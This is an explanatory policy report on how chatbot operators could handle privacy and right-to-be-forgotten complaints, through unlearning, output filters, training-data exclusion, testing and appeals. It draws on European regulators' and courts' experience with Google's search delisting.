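In some respects, this experiment was a harder test of unlearning than most real requests would be. The models had learned every fact perfectly, whereas a large model may have only a weak memory of one local newspaper article. The auditors also knew what a postcode looks like and which questions to ask. But a real operator would have to unlearn facts for thousands of people over several years, and any damage to the model could add up. The samples were also small, with only five people for postcodes and insurance numbers.

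Two other papers suggest better ways to check the result. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model before and after unlearning. It counts information found only in the old version as unlearned, and information found in both versions as residual knowledge. An operator using this measure should report how much remains as well as how much was removed. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) studied models that classify images. After unlearning, changes to the images too small for a person to notice made the models recognise about 11% of the images they were meant to have forgotten in one dataset, and more than 8% in another. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test more than the exact question in a complaint.

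For most private individuals, hidden traces matter less than what users see. A customer who types questions into a chatbot can't inspect its internal probabilities, so unlearning combined with a filter may protect the shop owner well in practice. Hidden traces matter more when a company publishes its model for anyone to download, because users can then run it without the company's filters and examine it as closely as the auditors did. They also matter to a regulator who orders a company to erase data, since asking the chatbot a few questions would not show whether the company had complied.

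Unlearning is poorly suited to fabricated claims because the model may have no record to erase. If the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name, unlearning it would remove something true about that person and might still not stop the model from accusing the shop owner of something similar.

### Removing data before the next training

An operator that regularly trains new models can leave a page out of the next model's training data. This is the most thorough way to deal with accurate information, because a model cannot memorise a page it wasn't trained on. The added cost is fairly small if the operator was already planning to train a new model.

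Finding all the copies is the hard part, because the shop owner's bankruptcy may also appear in a forum discussion, a business database and an archived version of the newspaper's website. A search for her name would find many of these, but also pages about other people with the same name, so somebody has to separate them. The operator also has to keep the exclusion in place for later models, or the article may return with the next download of the web.

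A new model may not be ready within the one to three months that the GDPR allows, and users of older models will not benefit from it, so the operator needs a filter in the meantime. The operator also has to exclude the article from retrieval, since a new model could otherwise find it online and repeat it.

A model may also give a false answer about a fact that was missing from its training data. Hu and colleagues' model trained without the private data gave uninformed answers when questioned. Removing someone's real birth date from the training data could therefore lead a model to give a wrong date, unless it has learned to answer "I don't know".

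### Remedies for the shop owner

If the shop owner has run her business without trouble since the bankruptcy and the operator has decided in her favour, the operator should drop the newspaper article from answers to questions about her. It should also keep her name out of answers to broader questions about bankruptcies in the town. It can limit both measures to users in Europe. The reviewer should then ask the model about her with web search switched off. If the model still mentions the bankruptcy, the operator needs a claim filter too. It should also leave the article out of the next training set, unless it wants to keep the information available in other countries. If she goes bankrupt again, someone should review the decision.

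Her home address needs a broader remedy. The operator can exclude the old directory page from all answers, because the page has little other use. It can also add a filter that recognises the address in its usual spellings, which is much easier than recognising an accusation. The filter must not block the address of her current shop. The operator should apply the filter worldwide, although European law may not require it, because an angry customer could ask a friend abroad to look up the address, and people outside Europe have no better reason to know where she lives than people in Europe do. The operator should also remove the page from future training data.

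For the fraud conviction, the operator should start with a claim filter that applies everywhere. If the conviction is that of a woman with the same name in another city, a note can help the model tell the two people apart by their towns and businesses. The court report should stay in retrieval and in the training data because it is accurate about the other woman. If the conviction never happened, there is no page to exclude, and the operator has to rely mainly on the filter.

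### Testing the remedy

The operator should test the chatbot before changing anything. If 12 out of 60 answers mention the conviction beforehand and none of 60 do afterwards, the fix has very probably worked for that question. If none mentioned it beforehand, 60 answers without it afterwards are almost no evidence that the fix worked.

In that case, the operator can test the claim filter directly. A reviewer could write 200 short texts that accuse the shop owner of fraud in different ways and languages, and another 200 that are harmless or concern the convicted namesake. The filter should block the first group and allow the second. This test measures missed accusations and wrongly blocked texts separately, and it doesn't require the chatbot to repeat the accusation.

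The tests of the chatbot itself should vary more than the wording:

| What to vary | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Can I trust her with a deposit?" | The fix covers only the reported question |
| Her name | "Who owns the bicycle shop there?" | The filter needs her full name |
| Direction | "Which local shops have gone bankrupt?" | The article returns through a broader search |
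| Language | The same questions in English and Polish | The filter works in one language only |
| Product | The app and the developer interface, with search on and off | Some users bypass the fix |
| Namesake | "What was the car dealer convicted of?" | The fix hides facts about another person |
| Other facts | "When does her shop open?" | The fix hides useful facts about her |

Each question needs repeated runs because the answers vary. Twenty questions in four languages, with search on and off, give 160 combinations, and ten runs of each produce 1,600 answers. A second model can read these and pass the suspicious ones to a reviewer, along with a random sample of the rest in case it misses something. The reported question needs more runs than the others, at least 59.

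For the last two rows of the table, the operator should compare the chatbot's answers before and after the fix. If the chatbot could describe the namesake's conviction before but now refuses, the filter is too broad. The tests should also include ordinary tasks, such as sorting a list that contains the shop owner's name. If a user pastes in the newspaper article and asks for a summary, the chatbot should still provide one.

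A fix can stop working when the operator releases a new model. The new model may phrase the accusation in a way the filter doesn't catch, or its training data may include a copy of the bankruptcy article that nobody excluded. The operator should save the test questions and rerun them before each release and whenever it changes the filter or the retrieval system. Repeating them every few months also makes sense, because a new website may copy the old directory.

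Repeating every test in full would become expensive. If an operator had fixed 10,000 claims, generating 1,600 answers for each would cost $160,000 per update at one cent per answer. A short version with 60 answers per claim would cost $6,000. The operator could use the short version for most updates and the full test for claims that reappear and for accusations of serious crimes, where a single missed answer can do a lot of harm.

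## Explaining decisions and handling appeals

Google emails its decision to the person who made the delisting request and briefly explains any refusal. Under the GDPR, a company that refuses a request must give its reasons and tell the person they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Very few people do either. Chatbot operators will have to write similar emails, but people who make requests to them will find it harder to check whether the operator did what it promised.

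### From a refusal to a court

An authority that receives a complaint can review the request and order the company to delist the page, and the company can challenge that order in court. A request can also reach the company through the authority. Google describes one from the Austrian authority that covered 12 pages about a fraternity's flyer quoting banned nationalist lyrics. The requester had faced legal proceedings over the flyer, but these were later dropped. Google delisted all 12 pages because the requester had been a student at the time and had no political role.

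Spain has the most detailed figures on what happens after Google refuses a request, though they come from a presentation by a lawyer for Google Spain. *“Derecho al olvido” y derecho al anonimato en el mundo digital* (Menéndez-Abascal, 2020) reported that fewer than 1% of Spanish requesters complained to the national authority, the AEPD, and that about 0.1% of requests ended up in court. Google had received 76,825 requests from Spain by then, which implies fewer than about 770 complaints and roughly 77 court cases. The AEPD had agreed with Google in about 45% of cases overall, but in more than 80% in the most recent months.

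The courts also began to rule for Google more often. In its first 18 judgments after the Google Spain ruling, Spain's National High Court rejected Google's appeals against the AEPD 14 times, according to *Novedades sobre el derecho al olvido* (Porxas and Grau, 2015). By 2020, Menéndez-Abascal counted 23 recent wins for Google and 8 losses. Google's reviewers may have learned what the AEPD expected of them, or the AEPD may have become stricter with requesters after losing in court, and the figures fit both explanations.

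In Sweden, the data protection authority reviewed 13 complaints from people who thought Google had wrongly refused them. In 2017 it ordered Google to act on five, as Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020) explains. (Datainspektionen was the authority's name at the time.)

An operator can't apply these rates to refusals in general, because people who complain probably have stronger cases, or stronger feelings, than people who give up. The rates also miss nearly all wrongly granted requests, because someone who gets a page delisted has no reason to complain to an authority. An operator could therefore get a low reversal rate by granting nearly every request.

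Some cases are close enough that reviewers disagree. A Spaniard identified as M.J.L. won at the AEPD, which ordered Google to stop showing a page in searches for his name. The National High Court annulled the order, and the Supreme Court upheld the annulment. The Tribunal Constitucional then sided with M.J.L. in *Sentencia 105/2022, de 13 de septiembre de 2022* (2022) because it saw no overriding public interest in showing critical opinions in searches for his name. The reviewer who first refused his request may have been wrong, but two courts later made the same error.

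An appeal can also end between the two positions. The AEPD had ordered Google to delist eight news articles about a sexual abuse case that ended in an acquittal. The Audiencia Nacional's *Sentencia de 22 de noviembre de 2019* (2019) let the articles stay in the results but required Google to put the one reporting the outcome first. (The Audiencia Nacional is the National High Court.)

### When the requester asks for slightly the wrong thing

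One of the five Swedish complaints shows how a request can fail on a technicality. It concerned a forum thread that described a man's ethnicity, religion, mental health, sexual preferences, family and address, and criminal charges against him. The man entered the thread's web address in Google's form and added in a later message that the whole thread violated his privacy. Datainspektionen ordered Google to delist a result that led to the thread's second page. Google instead delisted the first page, whose address differed only by two characters at the end.

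When the authority asked about this in 2018, Google replied that it would not delist the second page because the man had never specifically requested it. He then sent a new request, and Google delisted the page the same day. It had delisted other pages of the thread in 2014.

The Stockholm Administrative Court later rejected Google's approach. In *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*, Edvardsen quotes the judges: "Google cannot restrict the rights of the data subject by designing its form". The GDPR doesn't prescribe how a person must word a request, so a company has to consider everything the person sends. By that standard, Google's reply directing the Munich publishers' lawyers to an online form would also look doubtful if a private individual had written the letter.

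The ruling matters even more for chatbots because requesters can rarely describe the problem precisely. If the bicycle shop owner complains that a chatbot called her a convicted fraudster, her complaint should also cover a statement that she cheated her customers.

### The dispute over telling publishers

For several years, publishers provided the main check on wrongly granted requests. When Google delisted a page, it notified the site's owner if they had registered with its service for webmasters. The Audiencia Nacional's *SAN 1801/2019* (2019) reproduces the notice, which listed the affected URLs but not the requester's name or the searches involved. The notice also said that the name might appear only in a reader's comment. From September 2015, it invited site owners to send Google information that might justify reviewing the decision.

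Google told European regulators in 2014 that its notices to site owners made the process transparent and let it correct mistakes. It said information from those owners had already led it to reinstate some results (Fortune, 2014).

The regulators thought search companies had no legal basis for notifying publishers about delistings. According to the AEPD's summary of their position, publishers have no right to appear in search results, so a search company doesn't need to tell them about a delisting. The regulators accepted contact with publishers only before a decision, when the company needs more facts.

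In September 2016 the AEPD fined Google 150,000 euros for sending the notices. According to WILMAP, a Stanford University database on the liability of internet companies, the AEPD was concerned that a publisher could move the page to a new address, where the delisting would no longer apply, or compile lists of delisted pages. The AEPD also considered the notices personal data, since a publisher could easily work out who had made the request.

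Google challenged the fine. It said it had sent 42,808 notices and knew of no site owner who had used one maliciously against a requester. It also asked why it could lawfully notify a site owner before a decision but not after, when both notices reveal the same information. The question is fair, but a company that contacts publishers only when it lacks facts will expose far fewer people than one that notifies them routinely. The Spanish courts sided with Google. Tech Monitor reported that a judgment of 9 March 2020 had again overturned the AEPD's ban on notices.

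On 10 March, Datainspektionen reached the opposite conclusion and fined Google 75 million kronor, about 7 million euros. Of this, 50 million kronor was for the notices, and the rest was for failing to delist pages properly after the 2017 order. Google had delisted 5,690 URLs at the request of people in Sweden between May 2018 and February 2019, so the notices potentially affected thousands of people.

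Google had defended the notices with two arguments that don't fit together well. It said the notices might lead a site owner to take the page down, which would help the requester, and that they protected the public against wrong delistings, which would help the requester's opponents. Datainspektionen rejected both arguments because Google didn't know whether a site owner wanted to reconsider the page, and a site owner couldn't judge Google's decision without knowing what the requester had argued. The authority also objected to Google's form, which made people accept that Google might inform the site. It thought this could put people off making a request.

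In November 2020 the Stockholm court upheld the 50 million kronor fine for the notices but cut the other part of the fine from 25 million to 2 million. A year later an appeal court ordered Google to pay 50 million kronor, according to Lexology's *Swedish court upholds Google fine*. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear the case on 20 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC concerning data processing*.

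Part of the Stockholm court's reasoning is unconvincing, because a notice sent after a wrong delisting can still help reverse it, and Google said this had happened. The judges had found it hard to see how such a late notice could help prevent wrong delistings. Their better argument was that Google had already weighed both sides and decided for the requester, and that the notice then put that result at risk. They also thought the harm to free speech was small because the page itself stayed online.

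ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, called the Swedish order worrying in its statement *Right to be Forgotten*. In February 2024, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reported that Google's notices no longer listed the affected URLs and, citing the Guardian, that Google was applying the Swedish ruling globally. Newspapers well beyond Sweden now learn that Google has delisted something on their sites, but not which page, so they cannot object to a particular decision.

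### What newspapers did with the notices

The regulators had good reason to worry about lists. By December 2015, four British media organisations had used Google's notices to publish the addresses of 283 delisted pages: 167 from the BBC, 75 from the Telegraph, 37 from the Daily Mail and 4 from the Guardian. They gave transparency as their reason, and Google apparently didn't regard this as malicious.

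Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, read all 283 articles. The most prominent topics were violent crime, road accidents, drugs, murder, prostitution, financial misconduct and sexual assault. None of the four organisations had named the requesters, but the researchers identified 80 of them, who had requested the delisting of 103 of the articles. They also found two delisted articles in a Spanish newspaper that nobody had disclosed. They told Google what they had found and didn't publish any names.

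Of the 80 people, 70 were men and 14 were celebrities. The rest were mostly ordinary people, including civil servants, students and bank employees.

Xue and colleagues then looked for a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. They compared how often people searched for the requesters' names in the two months before and after an outlet published the link. Data were available for only 22 people, because hardly anyone searched for the others. Searches rose for 10 and fell for 12. On Twitter, mentions rose for 20 people and fell for 24. Most requesters therefore seem to have escaped wider attention, but a few had large increases, which may have been due to chance. We can also infer little from an average about the effect on someone whose employer reads the list.

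The researchers considered Google's decisions fair and reasonable overall, but strongly recommended that Google stop notifying site owners. They also warned that explaining its decisions in more detail could make requesters easier to identify.

An operator's list of suppressed names or pages is itself sensitive information. It contains what people least want others to know, and someone may be able to reconstruct part of it even if the operator never publishes a name. Journalists did something similar with the names ChatGPT blocked, looking into each person and asking what they had complained about.

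### Private decisions and public scrutiny

Many critics object that a private company settles disputes about speech out of public view. The requester presents a case, but nobody speaks for the public, and outsiders can't read the decision. David Jordan, the BBC's head of editorial policy, said people couldn't have a meaningful debate without knowing what Google was delisting. In 2015, 80 academics published an open letter calling on Google to release data about how it was applying the ruling.

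In practice, courts could not decide every delisting request. Google received about 3,400 requests a week in the year to February 2025. If courts see roughly one request in a thousand, as in Spain, sending them every request would multiply their delisting caseload by a thousand. Most of these cases would be about an old phone number or a page that doesn't mention the requester. People who wanted a home address delisted would have to wait months and perhaps pay a lawyer.

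Transparency has also improved. Google's public report now includes the categories its reviewers use. Bertram and colleagues mention the academics' letter as an example of the demand for data that their study was meant to address.

This answers only part of the criticism, because outsiders still can't check individual decisions. Publishing those decisions could expose requesters, as Xue and colleagues confirmed. Reversal rates wouldn't identify anyone, but Google's report leaves them out too. A regulator or another outside body could review a sample of cases confidentially.

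### Why a model needs different safeguards

A chatbot's operator gets even less outside scrutiny than a search engine does. A newspaper that notices one of its articles is missing from the search results for a name can investigate. But when a chatbot answers from memory, there may be no publisher with a reason to defend a true statement, and the operator would rather avoid a lawsuit than defend a statement that earns it nothing. Someone inside the company therefore has to argue for keeping accurate information.

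Users can't see what the chatbot has left out, either, so a paragraph without the shop owner's bankruptcy reads as if it were complete. Adding a message about her in particular would be a mistake, because a landlord who read it would know there was something to look for. Two of the people who complained to the AEPD about Google objected to a line under the results for their names saying that Google had removed two results after a legal request. A general statement is safer if the chatbot shows it for every private individual, whether or not they have complained. It could say that answers about people may leave out some information for privacy reasons.

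A granted request can also stop working later. In another of the Swedish complaints, a site republished the same content at a new address, and it returned to the search results. Datainspektionen criticised Google for leaving people to watch for this themselves and file a new request each time. With a chatbot, a model update can unintentionally have the same effect, and the person has no list of results to watch, so the operator should check by rerunning its saved tests.

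### What a decision notice should contain

The proposals from here on are inferences from the record of search delisting. Apart from the GDPR's basic duties, no authority seems to have prescribed them for chatbots.

Suppose the reviewer finds that the shop owner has gone bankrupt twice more since the first time and still takes large deposits. The operator removes the fraud conviction and her home address but keeps the bankruptcy. Its notice to her could look like this:

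| Part | What it would tell her | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on each claim | Conviction and address removed, bankruptcy kept with its date | One answer can contain claims that need different decisions |
| Reasons for the refusal | Two later bankruptcies, and customers who pay in advance | She can dispute specific facts |
| Tests | Which products the operator tested, when, and how many answers it checked | She can't easily repeat the tests herself |
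| Reach of the fix | It covers this company's products only, and the newspaper article stays online | She may need to contact others |
| If the claim returns | Reply with the case number; no new identity check | An update may undo the fix |
| Next steps | How to appeal, and which authority or court she can turn to | The GDPR requires the last two |

If the refusal gave only "public interest" as the reason, she would have to guess what it was based on. If one of the later bankruptcies belongs to a namesake, she can spot the mistake only if the notice mentions that bankruptcy. The operator should put these details behind a login rather than in the email, because a family member or colleague might see her inbox.

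### How an appeal could work

A different reviewer should handle the appeal and reconsider the whole complaint, including anything the complainant adds. The operator should keep blocking a serious, unsourced accusation until the appeal ends. If a blocked claim reappears after an update, the operator should reopen the case without waiting for a new complaint and tell the complainant what happened.

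The number of contested decisions is likely to be manageable. At the Spanish rates, the 12,000 requests a year estimated earlier for ChatGPT in the EU would lead to fewer than 120 complaints to authorities and about 12 court cases. Appeals within the company are free for requesters and would be more common.

Wrongly granted requests need a separate check because no requester will appeal them. For claims that have a real source, a second reviewer could argue for keeping the information before the operator removes it. The operator could also have an outside panel, bound to secrecy, re-examine 300 randomly chosen grants each year. If the panel considered 15 of them wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough for the operator to notice a team that grants too many requests.

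Users should be able to object as well. A journalist who finds that a chatbot leaves out a contractor's recent fraud conviction could send the operator the court report. The operator could review the case without saying whether anyone had asked for the omission. If it agreed with the journalist, it would restore the conviction to the chatbot's answers and send the contractor a new decision, which he could appeal.

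### What a public report should contain

Google's report is a reasonable model for request volumes, but a chatbot's operator would need to add several figures:

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Complaints and grant rates for fabricated claims, namesake confusion, outdated facts and private details | Whether people mainly complain about errors or about accurate information |
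| Remedies used, including full name blocks | Whether the operator removes more than it needs to |
| Median and slowest response times | Whether difficult cases get stuck |
| Refusals reversed by the operator, authorities and courts | How often requesters were right to object |
| Grants that the outside panel considered wrong | How often the public lost accurate information |
| Claims that came back after an update | Whether fixes last |

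Operators should count requests about a model's output separately from requests about users' own accounts. They should also publish the two error rates together, since a company can lower either one by raising the other.

Publishing small numbers can reveal who made a request. If a report showed one granted request from a politician in Luxembourg about a health condition, local journalists could probably guess who it was. The operator could combine countries or categories until each figure covers at least ten people. Publishing example decisions carries the same risk, even without names, because an unusual crime or job may be enough to identify someone. The operator could change such details, or invent a case that raises the same question, as long as it says so.
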